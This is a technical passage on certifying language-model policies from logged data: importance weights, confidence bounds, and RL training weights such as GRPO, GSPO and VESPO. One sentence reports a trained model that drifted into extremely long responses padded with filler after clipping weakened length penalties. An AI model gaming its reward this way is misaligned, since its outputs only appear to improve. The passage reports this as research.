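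where the averages are over the baseline's choices, s² limits the random variation in the reward for a given response, and R is the highest possible expected reward. Importance weighting achieves the same expression up to a constant factor, so no other method can do fundamentally better without assumptions about the reward. The number of actions does not appear. For pairs of situation and action that occur often, the second term drops out, as it did when the tester averaged the clicks for A and B separately. The size of the action space determines whether this saving is available.

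The theorem requires a log that is large relative to the most extreme weights. If W is roughly lognormal, the log in the running example would need more than 10¹³ responses. For logs of realistic size, the argument about hidden responses is more informative. Both results allow the reward of an unseen response to be anything within its range. A test can avoid them only by assuming something about the reward, such as that responses with similar embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) earn similar scores.

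### Evaluating coarser choices

A system built around a language model also makes decisions with few options, such as whether to search the web before answering. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluated only decisions of this kind. Their health coach chose one of four tool options (none, web search, running code or email) and one of two styles (concise or detailed), which gives eight combinations per turn. The model that wrote the text stayed fixed. If h is the combination chosen and g(y|h) is the probability of then writing text y, the weight is

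π(h)g(y|h) / [π₀(h)g(y|h)] = π(h)/π₀(h),

so the text cancels, however long it is. They capped the weights at 50, and the cap affected at most 0.29% of them.

Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its turns. The policy that always used a tool had the highest estimated combined reward, 0.304, but its 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlapped those of the three alternatives. It scored below the no-tool policy on both task outcomes and user satisfaction, and came first only after Ozolcer and Bae weighted these components by each user's health literacy. Among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it did worse than the no-tool policy on both components. The seven students were spread over four groups, so this result is more a warning that averages can hide harm to some users than a measurement of that harm.

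The study compared policies but did not apply an accept-or-keep rule with a fixed error rate. It also had to reconstruct the logging probabilities, because the coach had not recorded them. For tool choices, the reconstructed probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. An operator could avoid this error by choosing tools at random with known probabilities.

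Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn given the conversation so far and did not claim to measure the long-run value of a policy. A better first answer might make the conversation worse later, and evaluating single turns would miss that effect. Weighting whole conversations would bring back the product of ratios. If the baseline chose each of the eight combinations equally often and the candidate always chose the same one, a matching turn would have a weight of 8, and a ten-turn conversation in which every turn matched would have a weight of about a billion.

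A test on coarse choices can certify a new rule for selecting tools, but not a new model. Fine-tuning changes g, so the text's probability no longer cancels and π(h)/π₀(h) is the wrong weight. The fine-tuned model might give worse medical advice while making the same choices of tool and style, and the test would not detect it. Treating "which model answers" as the coarse action does not help, because the log contains only the baseline's responses.

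## How the confidence bound reacts to extreme weights

A certified test uses the weighted logged responses to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected reward. Each response has a weighted reward X = W·R, where W is its weight and R is its reward, between 0 and 1. The average of n weighted rewards is X̄, and their sample variance is s². The usual bounds start from an average and subtract a penalty to allow for the chance that the sample overstates the expected reward. Extreme weights enlarge this penalty, in some bounds even when none appear in the log.

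### Penalties that depend on the largest possible weight

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the lower bound

X̄ − b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where b is the largest value that X can take. It assumes only that the observations are independent and lie between 0 and b. In the running example, where the candidate shifts every 50/50 word choice to 55/45, no token ratio exceeds 1.1, yet over 1,000 tokens W can reach 1.1^1,000, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. With 100,000 logged responses and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 10³⁹. Bringing it down to 0.02 would take about 2 × 10⁸⁶ responses.

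The *empirical Bernstein* bound makes the same assumptions but also uses the sample variance:

X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here the penalty for the range shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but reducing it to 0.02 would still take about 10⁴⁴ responses. Both bounds account for the largest possible weight, which never occurs in practice. The baseline would have to pick the candidate's preferred word at all 1,000 positions, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

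Thomas and colleagues met the same problem with episodes of only 20 steps when they applied both bounds to 100,000 trajectories from a simplified mountain car task. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Although the quantity being estimated cannot be negative, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million and empirical Bernstein gave one of about −130,000.

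### Truncating large weights

Their solution was to replace each X by Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c and apply the empirical Bernstein bound to Y:

Ȳ − √(2s_Y² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range is now c, however large the weights are. Because Y never exceeds X, the expected value of Y is at most the candidate's expected reward, so a lower bound on the former is also a valid lower bound on the latter. The argument holds only if the observations are independent and non-negative and the threshold does not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore chose c using a twentieth of the data and computed the bound from the rest. In the mountain car example, the best threshold was around 100 and the lower bound was 0.154.

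By comparison, *Anderson's inequality*, an older bound that also avoids b, gave 0.055. It amounts to setting the largest values in the sample to zero, up to a share of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), and averaging. In the running example with 100,000 responses, it would set the top 430 to zero. If log W is roughly normal, these carry about 70% of the expected total weight, so the bound would be about 0.3 even if every response earned 1.

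Truncation loses less, but the loss still grows quickly with length. The table shows the truncated bound for the running example, with 100,000 logged responses, δ = 0.05 and the best choice of c. It assumes that every response earns the maximum reward of 1 and that log W is normal.

| Tokens per response | True expected reward | Typical lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.61 |
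| 2,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 1 | below 0.001 |

At 1,000 tokens, the test would almost never replace a baseline that earns 0.75, even with a candidate that earns nearly 1. At 5,000 tokens, it keeps practically any baseline, so it stays within its error limit but rejects nearly every improvement.

The proof also fails if rewards can be negative. A response with a negative reward may then have a large weight, and truncating that weight would raise the average. Thomas and colleagues rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 for this reason. Reward models often produce unbounded scores, so an operator would have to clip them first, and the test would certify improvement in the clipped score.

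### Student's t and the bootstrap

*Student's t* gives the lower bound X̄ − t·s/√n, where t is about 1.645 for a large log and δ = 0.05. The bound does not depend on the largest possible weight. It assumes that X̄ is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large enough n if the variance is finite.

This bound also requires a lot of data. If the second moment of the weighted reward in the running example is near 21,000, then s is about 145. The test can certify a gain of 0.02 only if the penalty is no larger than 0.02, so n must be at least (1.645 × 145/0.02)², or about 140 million logged responses. With fresh responses from the candidate, s is at most 0.5 and about 1,700 responses are enough. Both figures are calculated as if the baseline's average reward were known, and at either sample size a candidate with a true gain of 0.02 has only an even chance of passing.

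Even 140 million responses are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) estimates that for a skewed gamma distribution, t intervals need roughly 5,000 observations before their one-sided error rates are within 10% of the intended value. The required number grows with the square of the skewness. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, while the skewness of W in the running example is about 2 million, so comparable accuracy would take more than 10¹⁵ responses.

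A bound without the normal assumption cannot do much better in general if it uses the plain weighted average. Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that for some pairs of policies the error exceeds a multiple of √(E[W²]/(δn)) with probability at least δ. The data needed can therefore grow like 1/δ, whereas for well-behaved averages they grow like ln(1/δ). They restored the slower growth by replacing W with W/(1 − λ + λW), which cannot exceed 1/λ. With a suitable λ and rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate exceeds the truth by at most

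(2 + √3) · √(2E[W²] ln(1/δ) / (3n))

with probability 1 − δ. The second moment is still there. In the running example, reducing this margin to 0.02 would take about 1.5 billion responses.

The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty from the log itself. It draws n values from the log with replacement, averages them and repeats this many times. The simplest lower bound at δ = 0.05 is the 5th percentile of these averages. Thomas and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions and a corrected version, BCa, which takes the percentile Φ(z_L) instead, with

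z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645. The correction z₀ depends on how many of the resampled averages fall below X̄, and the constant a measures skewness. If z₀ and a are both zero, the result is again the 5th percentile. The method assumes that the log resembles the distribution it came from. No resample can contain a weight larger than the largest one in the log, so the bootstrap cannot account for larger weights missing from the log.

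### Rewards and costs fail in opposite directions

The estimate is too low when the log is missing a response that would have had a huge weight. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill simulated a task in which half the episodes lasted 2 steps and half lasted 80. One policy earned about 39.5 on average, nearly all of it in the long episodes. The median weighted estimate was 0.010, because the log had almost no long episodes similar to those the policy would produce. They warn that in applications such as dialogue systems, this underestimation can favour policies that produce shorter episodes.

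Underestimating is a safe error for a lower bound on reward. A response with a huge weight could in principle cause an overestimate instead, but the t bound largely prevents this. Suppose one weighted reward X is far larger than all the others. It adds X/n to the average, but it also raises the standard error s/√n to about X/n, so the bound falls to about X/n − 1.645·X/n, which is negative. The bound is still negative with two such responses and becomes positive with three.

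Thomas and colleagues saw this caution in a simulation with a gamma distribution whose upper tail resembled that of weighted returns. Over 100,000 trials at each sample size from 20 to 2,000, the truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the sample grew, while BCa stayed near 5% throughout. They noted that for other distributions both the t bound and BCa can exceed the permitted rate.

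The same missed responses are dangerous when the test uses an upper bound on a cost. Suppose that the baseline writes a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the candidate once in 10. An operator wants to certify that the candidate's rate is below 1%, using a log of 1,000 baseline responses. Harmful responses have a weight of 1,000 and a cost of 1, and all others have a weight of 0.9 and a cost of 0. About 90% of such logs contain no harmful response. Every weighted cost in them is zero, so the average, the sample variance and the t-based upper bound are also zero. The test therefore accepts a candidate with ten times the permitted harm rate about 90% of the time, although the operator asked for an error rate of 5%. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample consists of zeros.

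If the rare responses instead earn 1 and all others earn 0, with the same weights and formula, the candidate's true expected reward is 0.1. The t-based lower bound exceeds this value only when the log contains at least three rare responses, which happens in about 0.02% of logs.

Truncation cannot protect an upper bound on cost, because it lowers the estimate further. The operator can instead weight the absence of harm, 1 − C, where C is the cost, then compute a lower bound on its average and subtract that bound from 1. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "mirroring trick" and traces its use in off-policy evaluation to 2015 work by Thomas and colleagues. In a log without harmful responses, each weighted value of 1 − C is 0.9, so the upper bound on harm is about 0.1 and the test rejects the candidate. The weights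 should average 1, and any shortfall counts as possible harm.

This protection loosens the bound when responses are long. At 1,000 tokens, the truncated lower bound was 0.61 for a quantity that always equals 1. A candidate that never does harm would therefore get an upper bound of 0.39 on its harm rate, which is far too high for most safety requirements.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the total weight instead of by n:

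ΣWR / ΣW.

The self-normalized estimate, which divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights, always lies between the smallest and largest logged rewards. It usually varies less than the plain average of weighted rewards, but it is biased. With a single logged response, the weight cancels and the estimate is that response's reward, so on average it equals the baseline's reward regardless of the candidate. In a large log where one response has 90% of the total weight, the estimate is within 0.1 of that response's reward if rewards range from 0 to 1.

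Self-normalisation also removes the protection that non-negative rewards gave the lower bound. If harmful responses in the example above earn 0 and all others earn 1, the baseline earns 0.9999 on average and the candidate 0.9. In the 90% of logs without a harmful response, the plain weighted average is 0.9 and the candidate fails. The self-normalised estimate is exactly 1 in those logs and in every bootstrap resample of them, so the candidate passes. Dividing by the observed total weight amounts to assuming that the missing responses would have been like the logged ones.

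Doroudi and colleagues found that self-normalisation can also rank policies wrongly. They compared two policies that were equally far from the logging policy. One collected small immediate rewards, and the other earned more by moving to the end of a chain of ten states. With 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, the plain average ranked the worse policy first about 60% of the time, and the self-normalised average about 95%.

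Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a lower bound that allows for the bias. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for x ≥ 2, the candidate's expected reward is at least

B · (v − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

where v is the self-normalised estimate, taking v − ε as zero if it is negative. The margin ε reflects how far single responses can move the estimate. The factor B is at most 1 and shrinks as the policies move apart. Computing B and ε takes repeated new draws from the baseline for the logged prompts, though these draws need no rewards. The proof requires exactly one action per situation to earn 1 and all others to earn 0. This suits classification, but an open-ended prompt usually has many good responses.

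In a test with 10,000 observations and an effective sample size of 655, the bound stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions. At low error rates it was tighter than the other bounds with guarantees, though still well below the true value. An approximate method based on empirical likelihood was much closer on average but exceeded its allowed error rate when δ was small.

The ordinary bootstrap with self-normalised weights can also miss real improvements. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) trained policies on logged mountain car data and tested them after each of ten rounds. Two of the three learning algorithms produced policies that clearly beat the logging policy, but the bootstrap test detected neither improvement.

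### Bounds that stay valid while data accumulate

A standard confidence bound is valid for one sample size, fixed in advance. If an operator collects more data after an inconclusive result and recomputes the bound, the error rate can rise above δ. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) gives bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the operator can check the bound after every response and stop at any time.

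The construction imagines a gambler who bets that the candidate's expected reward is higher than some value v. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each logged response multiplies it by

1 + λ(WR − v).

The gambler chooses the stake λ from earlier data, keeping it below 1/v. Since WR is never negative, the money cannot fall below zero, however large the weights are. If v is the true expected reward, the game is fair, and by *Ville's inequality* the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the test can therefore reject v once the gambler has 20 units. The lower bound is the smallest value not yet rejected. The main method of Karampatziakis and colleagues adds a second bet, on whether the weights average 1. This tightens the bounds but requires a known maximum weight.

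They used the method for "gated deployment", in which a candidate policy replaces the baseline once the lower bound on the difference in reward, computed from the baseline's data, exceeds zero. The task was classifying images of handwritten digits, with ten possible actions and weights of at most 100. The candidate was better by about 0.17, and the test needed 657 logged decisions to show that it was better at δ = 0.01. A comparison that ran both policies needed 440 decisions, 220 for each, so with weights of this size logged data were almost as useful as fresh data.

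Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the method to logging policies and situations that change over time. Their bounds need no maximum weight, and their width depends on the observed variance. In simulations with a fixed sample size, these bounds were clearly tighter than the 2015 truncated bound. In the running example, a well-chosen fixed stake would typically give a lower bound of about 0.77 at 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.61 from truncation. At 5,000 tokens, the lower bound would still be close to zero because no stake can make up for responses missing from the log.

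### Testing one candidate after another

A bound that allows unlimited looks at one candidate does not control the chance of error across unlimited candidates. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (2015) stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017) corrected this to min(1, kδ) in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. Thomas noted that this limit may be too high, but because the rounds share training data, it remained unproved whether the formula for independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)^k, applies.

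With δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. If every candidate were bad, 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one error. To limit the chance of any error in a year of weekly releases to 5%, an operator could run each test at δ = 0.05/52, or about 0.001. Under the normal approximation, each test in the running example would then need about 500 million responses instead of 140 million. In the worst case that Metelli and colleagues describe, the number of responses needed would grow 52-fold.

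Reusing old test data reduces the need for new data but weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues kept earlier test data in their repeated procedure, although the results of earlier tests had influenced which policies collected the later training data. They expected the truncated bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the resulting bias, but a tighter bound leaves less margin for it. The strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

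The reward level a candidate must reach also matters. If an operator compares each candidate with its immediate predecessor instead of the initial policy and tolerates a loss of 0.01 each time, ten correct acceptances can lower the expected reward by a total of 0.1.

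## Whether reweighting by token, prefix or whole response helps

Training a language model by reinforcement learning uses the same importance weights as testing one. A developer typically generates a large batch of responses with the current model, scores them, and splits the batch across several updates. By the last update, the model differs from the one that wrote the responses, so each response should count in proportion to its importance weight W. Because the variance of W grows exponentially with length, researchers have looked for lower-variance weights that use single tokens, prefixes or a rescaled W.

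A certified test could use any of these weights, but for a different purpose. Training needs a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the reward. A slightly wrong direction can still be useful, since the next batch comes from the updated model and gives a chance to correct the error. A test makes a single decision and needs an estimate of the candidate's expected reward whose error it can bound. Whether a weight is suitable for testing depends on what the weighted average estimates, so good training results don't show that it is.

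### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The baseline picks A or B and then C or D, each with probability 50%. The responses AD and BC earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, so the baseline's expected reward is 0.50. The candidate picks A with probability 90% and, independently, C with probability 90%. It writes AD and BC 9% of the time each, so its expected reward is 0.18. Every token ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

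| Response | Reward | Whole-response weight W | First-order weight | W^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | 3.24 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| AD | 1 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| BC | 1 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| BD | 0 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

A large log from the baseline contains the four responses about equally often. With whole-response weights, the average is (0.36 + 0.36)/4 = 0.18, which is correct. The first-order weight is 1 + (ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two token ratios. It adds the effects of the two tokens instead of multiplying them, and gives (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50, the same as the baseline. Using the square root of W as the weight, and dividing by the sum of these square roots, gives 1.2/3.2 = 0.375.

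If the required level were 0.30, a test based on either of the last two estimates would accept a candidate whose true value is 0.18. More data would make this mistake more likely, because the estimates would vary less around the wrong values.

### Single-token ratios

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) and *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) are two standard training algorithms that weight each token by its own ratio. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of responses and gives each one an *advantage* Â, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then maximises the average over tokens of

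min(ρₜÂ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, once a token in an above-average response has a ratio of 1.2, making it still more likely adds nothing to the objective. PPO uses the same expression but takes its advantages from a separate model trained to predict rewards.

The justification for treating tokens separately is the first-order approximation from the example. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as 1 + dₜ and expand the product:

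W = (1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) … (1 + d_T) ≈ 1 + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T.

This approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the differences. It requires the two models to be close, so the responses must be recent and the training and text generation programs must be numerically consistent.

The average of R·(ρₜ − 1) over the baseline's responses is the change in expected reward if the candidate chose only token t and the baseline chose the rest. The first-order estimate adds these changes over all positions, so it leaves out interactions between tokens. In the example, letting the candidate choose only one of the two tokens doesn't change the expected reward, whichever token it chooses. A different candidate that picks A and D with probability 90% each would earn 0.82, but its first-order estimate is also 0.50.

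The approximation is poor in the running example, where the candidate shifts each 50/50 word choice to 55/45 over 1,000 tokens. A response with 500 ratios of 1.1 and 500 ratios of 0.9 has a true weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007, but its first-order weight is 1 because the ratios' deviations from 1 cancel. More than a third of the baseline's responses would have negative first-order weights, although true weights are never negative. The first-order weight does vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 145 for W. A log of 100,000 responses therefore gives a precise estimate, but it estimates the first-order approximation rather than the candidate's actual performance.

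*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* makes the same distinction for gradients. Whole-response weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true expected reward, while token ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a substitute objective built around the policy that wrote the responses. Clipping adds further bias. A certified test could compute a valid confidence interval for the substitute objective, but connecting that interval to the candidate's reward would require a separate argument.

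### Prefix products

A compromise is to weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including it, ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ. Several papers from 2026 use this prefix product, which is the same as the per-decision weight for older reinforcement learning problems. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, shows that it is exact for text, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. If Aₜ is the advantage of token t under the baseline, meaning the amount by which it raises or lowers the expected final reward when the baseline writes the rest, then

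candidate's reward = baseline's reward + Σₜ E[ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ · Aₜ].

In the two-token example, the first token has an advantage of zero, since the baseline earns 0.50 on average after either A or B. The second token has an advantage of 0.5 if it completes AD or BC and −0.5 otherwise. The weighted average is

(0.36 + 0.36 − 3.24 − 0.04) × 0.5/4 = −0.32,

so the formula gives the correct value of 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18.

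This formula would be hard to use in a test on real text because it needs the advantage of every token, and the log contains only final rewards. A model could predict the advantages, but its errors would enter the estimate. The weights also grow along the response, and the last one is the full W. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the prefix product at every earlier position has lower variance than W, as long as the two policies still differ after that position. Early tokens therefore receive less noisy updates in training, but the weights near the end remain large.

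If the final reward replaces the advantage, the average of ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ · R estimates a different quantity, the reward of a hybrid system in which the candidate writes the first t tokens and the baseline finishes the response. In the running example, a log of 100,000 responses is equivalent to about 37,000 fresh samples from a hybrid that switches after 100 tokens. A test could certify this hybrid, but an operator who wants to deploy the candidate for the whole response would learn little from the result.

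Siboni tested the exact correction on a problem with four possible tokens and six-token responses, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. The weight on each token is ρₜ multiplied by the earlier ratios raised to a power α, so α = 0 gives PPO's weights and α = 1 gives the full prefix product. At the largest difference between policies that Siboni tried, the mean squared error of the estimated improvement from a single response was 0.296 for α = 0, 0.203 for α = 0.25 and 2.90 for α = 1. Only the full product was unbiased, but its error was about ten times PPO's after six tokens. PPO's bias was tiny, yet its average gradient had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient. A weight can therefore be adequate for estimating a value but poor for training, or the reverse.

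The methods that developers actually train with therefore modify the product:

- Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, multiply the current ratio by the smallest earlier ratio. In the running example, the smallest ratio is almost always 0.9 after the first few tokens, so the weight is 0.81 or 0.99 however long the prefix is.
- Zhang and colleagues keep the product but clip it, with limits that widen in proportion to √t on a logarithmic scale. They also give every token in a response the same advantage, based on the final reward, although their proof of unbiasedness requires a separate advantage for each token.
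- Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, take the t-th root of the product, which turns it into an average ratio per token.

Each of these changes introduces bias, but they can still help with training. Cai and colleagues report average scores up to 48% higher than GRPO's on mathematics and up to 12% higher on programming.

### Exact weights for whole responses

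Of these weights, only the full weight W gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's reward from final scores alone. Training can sometimes use it because the model changes little between generating a batch and the last update on that batch. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured log W for 217,454 responses over a full training run. Its distribution was close to normal, with slightly heavier tails, and its standard deviation was about 0.0304 times the square root of the response length. A change of one standard deviation in log W therefore multiplies or divides W by about 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and by about 21 at 10,000.

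These weights vary much less than those of a finished candidate. In the running example, the finished candidate's log W has a standard deviation of about 3.2 at 1,000 tokens, slightly more than a single batch's updates produced at 10,000. A test of one batch's updates might be feasible for short responses, but a fine-tuned model accumulates the changes from many batches.

Even so, Mao and colleagues clipped W in training. In their comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one method capped W at 1.667 for above-average responses of any length. Its final checkpoint averaged 46.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for GRPO and 49.0% for a version with limits proportional to the square root of the length. The fixed cap affected long responses more often, and the model's responses later became extremely long, with filler making up much of the added text. The researchers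 suggest that clipping had suppressed the penalties for long incorrect answers.

A lower bound computed from a capped W remains valid if rewards are non-negative, as with the truncated confidence bound. But training algorithms also use negative advantages and clip them by different rules, so their clipped averages are not lower bounds on the candidate's reward.

### GSPO and the length-normalised weight

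*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO) replaces W with its T-th root:

W^(1/T) = exp[(log ρ₁ + log ρ₂ + … + log ρ_T)/T].

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team proposed weighting each response by the nth root of its probability ratio, where n is the number of tokens in the response. They argued that GRPO's token weights mostly add noise, because each weight is based on a single sample, which is not enough to correct a distribution. They also reasoned that the weight should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They took the root to reduce variance and to keep the weights in a similar numerical range for responses of all lengths. The team's later paper on the first-order approximation is more favourable to token ratios, provided that the model being trained stays close to the one that generated the responses.

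The main experiment used a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which activates only some of its components, called experts, for each token. Each batch was split into four portions for successive updates. GSPO's clipping limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, yet it achieved higher training rewards and better results on mathematics and programming benchmarks with the same amount of computation. The paper plots these results but doesn't give final scores.

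GSPO also trained stably without storing and reusing the model's original choice of experts, a step GRPO needed to train normally. After each update, about 10% of the experts that the model activated for the same response changed, which made single-token ratios fluctuate sharply. GSPO didn't need the extra step because averaging over the whole response smooths out these fluctuations.

The limits apply to a root of W, so they allow a much wider range for W itself. That range is about 0.74 to 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and about 0.05 to 55 for one of 10,000 tokens. This scale makes GSPO practical for deciding which responses to leave out of an update.

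The same smoothing is a serious problem for estimating the candidate's reward. In the two-token example, the estimate of 0.375 is exactly the expected reward of a policy that picks A and C with probability 75% each, because 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Taking the square root of W moves the estimate only part of the way from the baseline to the candidate. With 1,000 tokens, the exponent is 1/1,000, and the estimate corresponds to a policy that is almost the same as the baseline.

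For instance, a weight of e^(−5), or about 0.007, normalises to e^(−0.005), or 0.995. In the running example, nearly all normalised weights lie between 0.989 and 1.001, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the self-normalised estimate can differ from the baseline's average reward by at most about 0.002. A test based on this estimate would in effect compare the baseline with itself and would miss even a large improvement or decline. Cai and colleagues' theorem about their own root shows the same effect. If the log ratios are independent and normal, the variance of the product grows exponentially with length, while the variance of its root shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

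Normalisation also makes weights incomparable between responses of different lengths. If the average log ratio per token is 0.005, W is about 1.6 for a 100-token response and about 148 for a 1,000-token response, yet both normalise to 1.005. Shen and colleagues identify this as a source of bias.

### VESPO and softened weights

Shen and colleagues' own method, VESPO, keeps the whole-response weight but passes it through a smooth function:

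φ(W) = W^a · exp(b(1 − W)).

The function equals 1 when W = 1 and falls towards zero when W is very small or very large. In training, a = 2 and b = 3 for responses with above-average rewards, and a = 3 and b = 2 for the rest. A response with W = 10 and an above-average reward gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it has practically no influence.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained three models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varied how many successive updates used each batch of responses. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

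| Method | 8 updates per batch | 64 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0% | 48.6% |
| GSPO | 59.1% | 47.6% |
| VESPO | 70.0% | 61.8% |

The advantage was smaller on the other models. With eight updates per batch, VESPO scored 28.3% on the smallest, compared with 26.8% for GRPO, and tied with another recent method at 60.9% on the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores come from each method's best checkpoint, chosen by average accuracy, so they probably overstate every method's accuracy somewhat. When Shen and colleagues added GSPO's length normalisation to VESPO, training collapsed after about 350 steps. They attribute this to long responses dominating the updates and pushing the model towards even longer ones.

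Any non-negative softened weight φ(W) defines a third distribution, Q, in which each response has a probability proportional to its baseline probability times φ(W). The self-normalised average with these weights estimates the expected reward under Q. VESPO chooses Q to lean towards the new policy while limiting the average of W under Q, which keeps the gradient's variance under control.

Q can be very different from the candidate. In the two-token example, VESPO's training weights are about 0.88 for AD and BC, 0.39 for AC and almost zero for BD. The self-normalised average reward under these weights is 0.82, but the candidate's true expected reward is 0.18. The candidate writes AC 81% of the time, but AC also has the largest value of W, so the function reduces its weight the most. VESPO's weights are meant for shaping updates rather than estimating a reward, and the example shows why a test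 cannot simply adopt them.

With a = 3 and b = 2, the function would give a valid lower bound for non-negative rewards. φ(W) never exceeds W in this version, so the plain average of φ(W)·R has an expected value no higher than the candidate's reward, as with truncation. The function is also bounded, so standard concentration inequalities apply. However, it almost discards the large weights, which carry most of the information about the candidate. In the running example, if every response earned a reward of 1, the expected value of this average would be only about 0.06, while truncation with a well-chosen threshold gave a lower bound of 0.61.

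### Bounding the error of the token-level objective

Token ratios could still support a guarantee if the error of the first-order approximation had a known limit. *Trust-region* theory tries to provide one by requiring the new policy to stay within a small distance of the old one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact identity for language models:

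candidate's reward − baseline's reward = L − Δ,

where

L = E[R · Σₜ(ρₜ − 1)] and

Δ = E[R · Σₜ(ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂…ρ_T)].

Both averages are over the baseline's responses. L is the first-order prediction of the gain, and Δ is the error in that prediction. In the two-token example, L is 0 and Δ is 0.32. Because Δ contains the same long products as W, estimating Δ from the log is no easier than using whole-response weights. The theory instead gives the largest value Δ could have.

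The bound uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. For example, the distance between a 50/50 and a 55/45 distribution is 0.05. If v is the largest distance between the two models' next-token distributions after any prefix, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Δ is at most 2T(T − 1)v². The bound grows roughly as T² because a change at one position alters the prefixes of all later positions. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and each pair can contribute up to 4v². The two-token example has one pair and v = 0.4, so the bound is 0.64, twice the actual error.

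By Pinsker's inequality, v² is at most half the KL divergence, so a cap κ on the KL divergence at each token limits the error to T(T − 1)κ. With T = 4,096 tokens and κ = 10⁻⁴, the limit is about 1,700. The reward can change by at most 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. Even at 100 tokens, the same cap gives a limit of 0.99.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted gain L is at most T·v, so the bound can certify an improvement only if T·v exceeds 2T(T − 1)v². This means v must be below 1/(2(T − 1)). At 4,096 tokens, that limit is about 0.00012, so the candidate could shift a 50/50 choice to at most 50.012% against 49.988%.

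### Trust Region Masking and later bounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the dependence on length. The older argument assumes that the difference between the two models' prefixes grows in proportion to the number of tokens so far. Their first improvement adds up the KL divergences along the prefix and applies Pinsker's inequality to the total. The difference then grows only with the square root of the number of tokens, and the limit on the error becomes

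(4/3) · T^(3/2) · κ,

as long as κ is at most 2/T. For the same 4,096 tokens and cap, this is 35.

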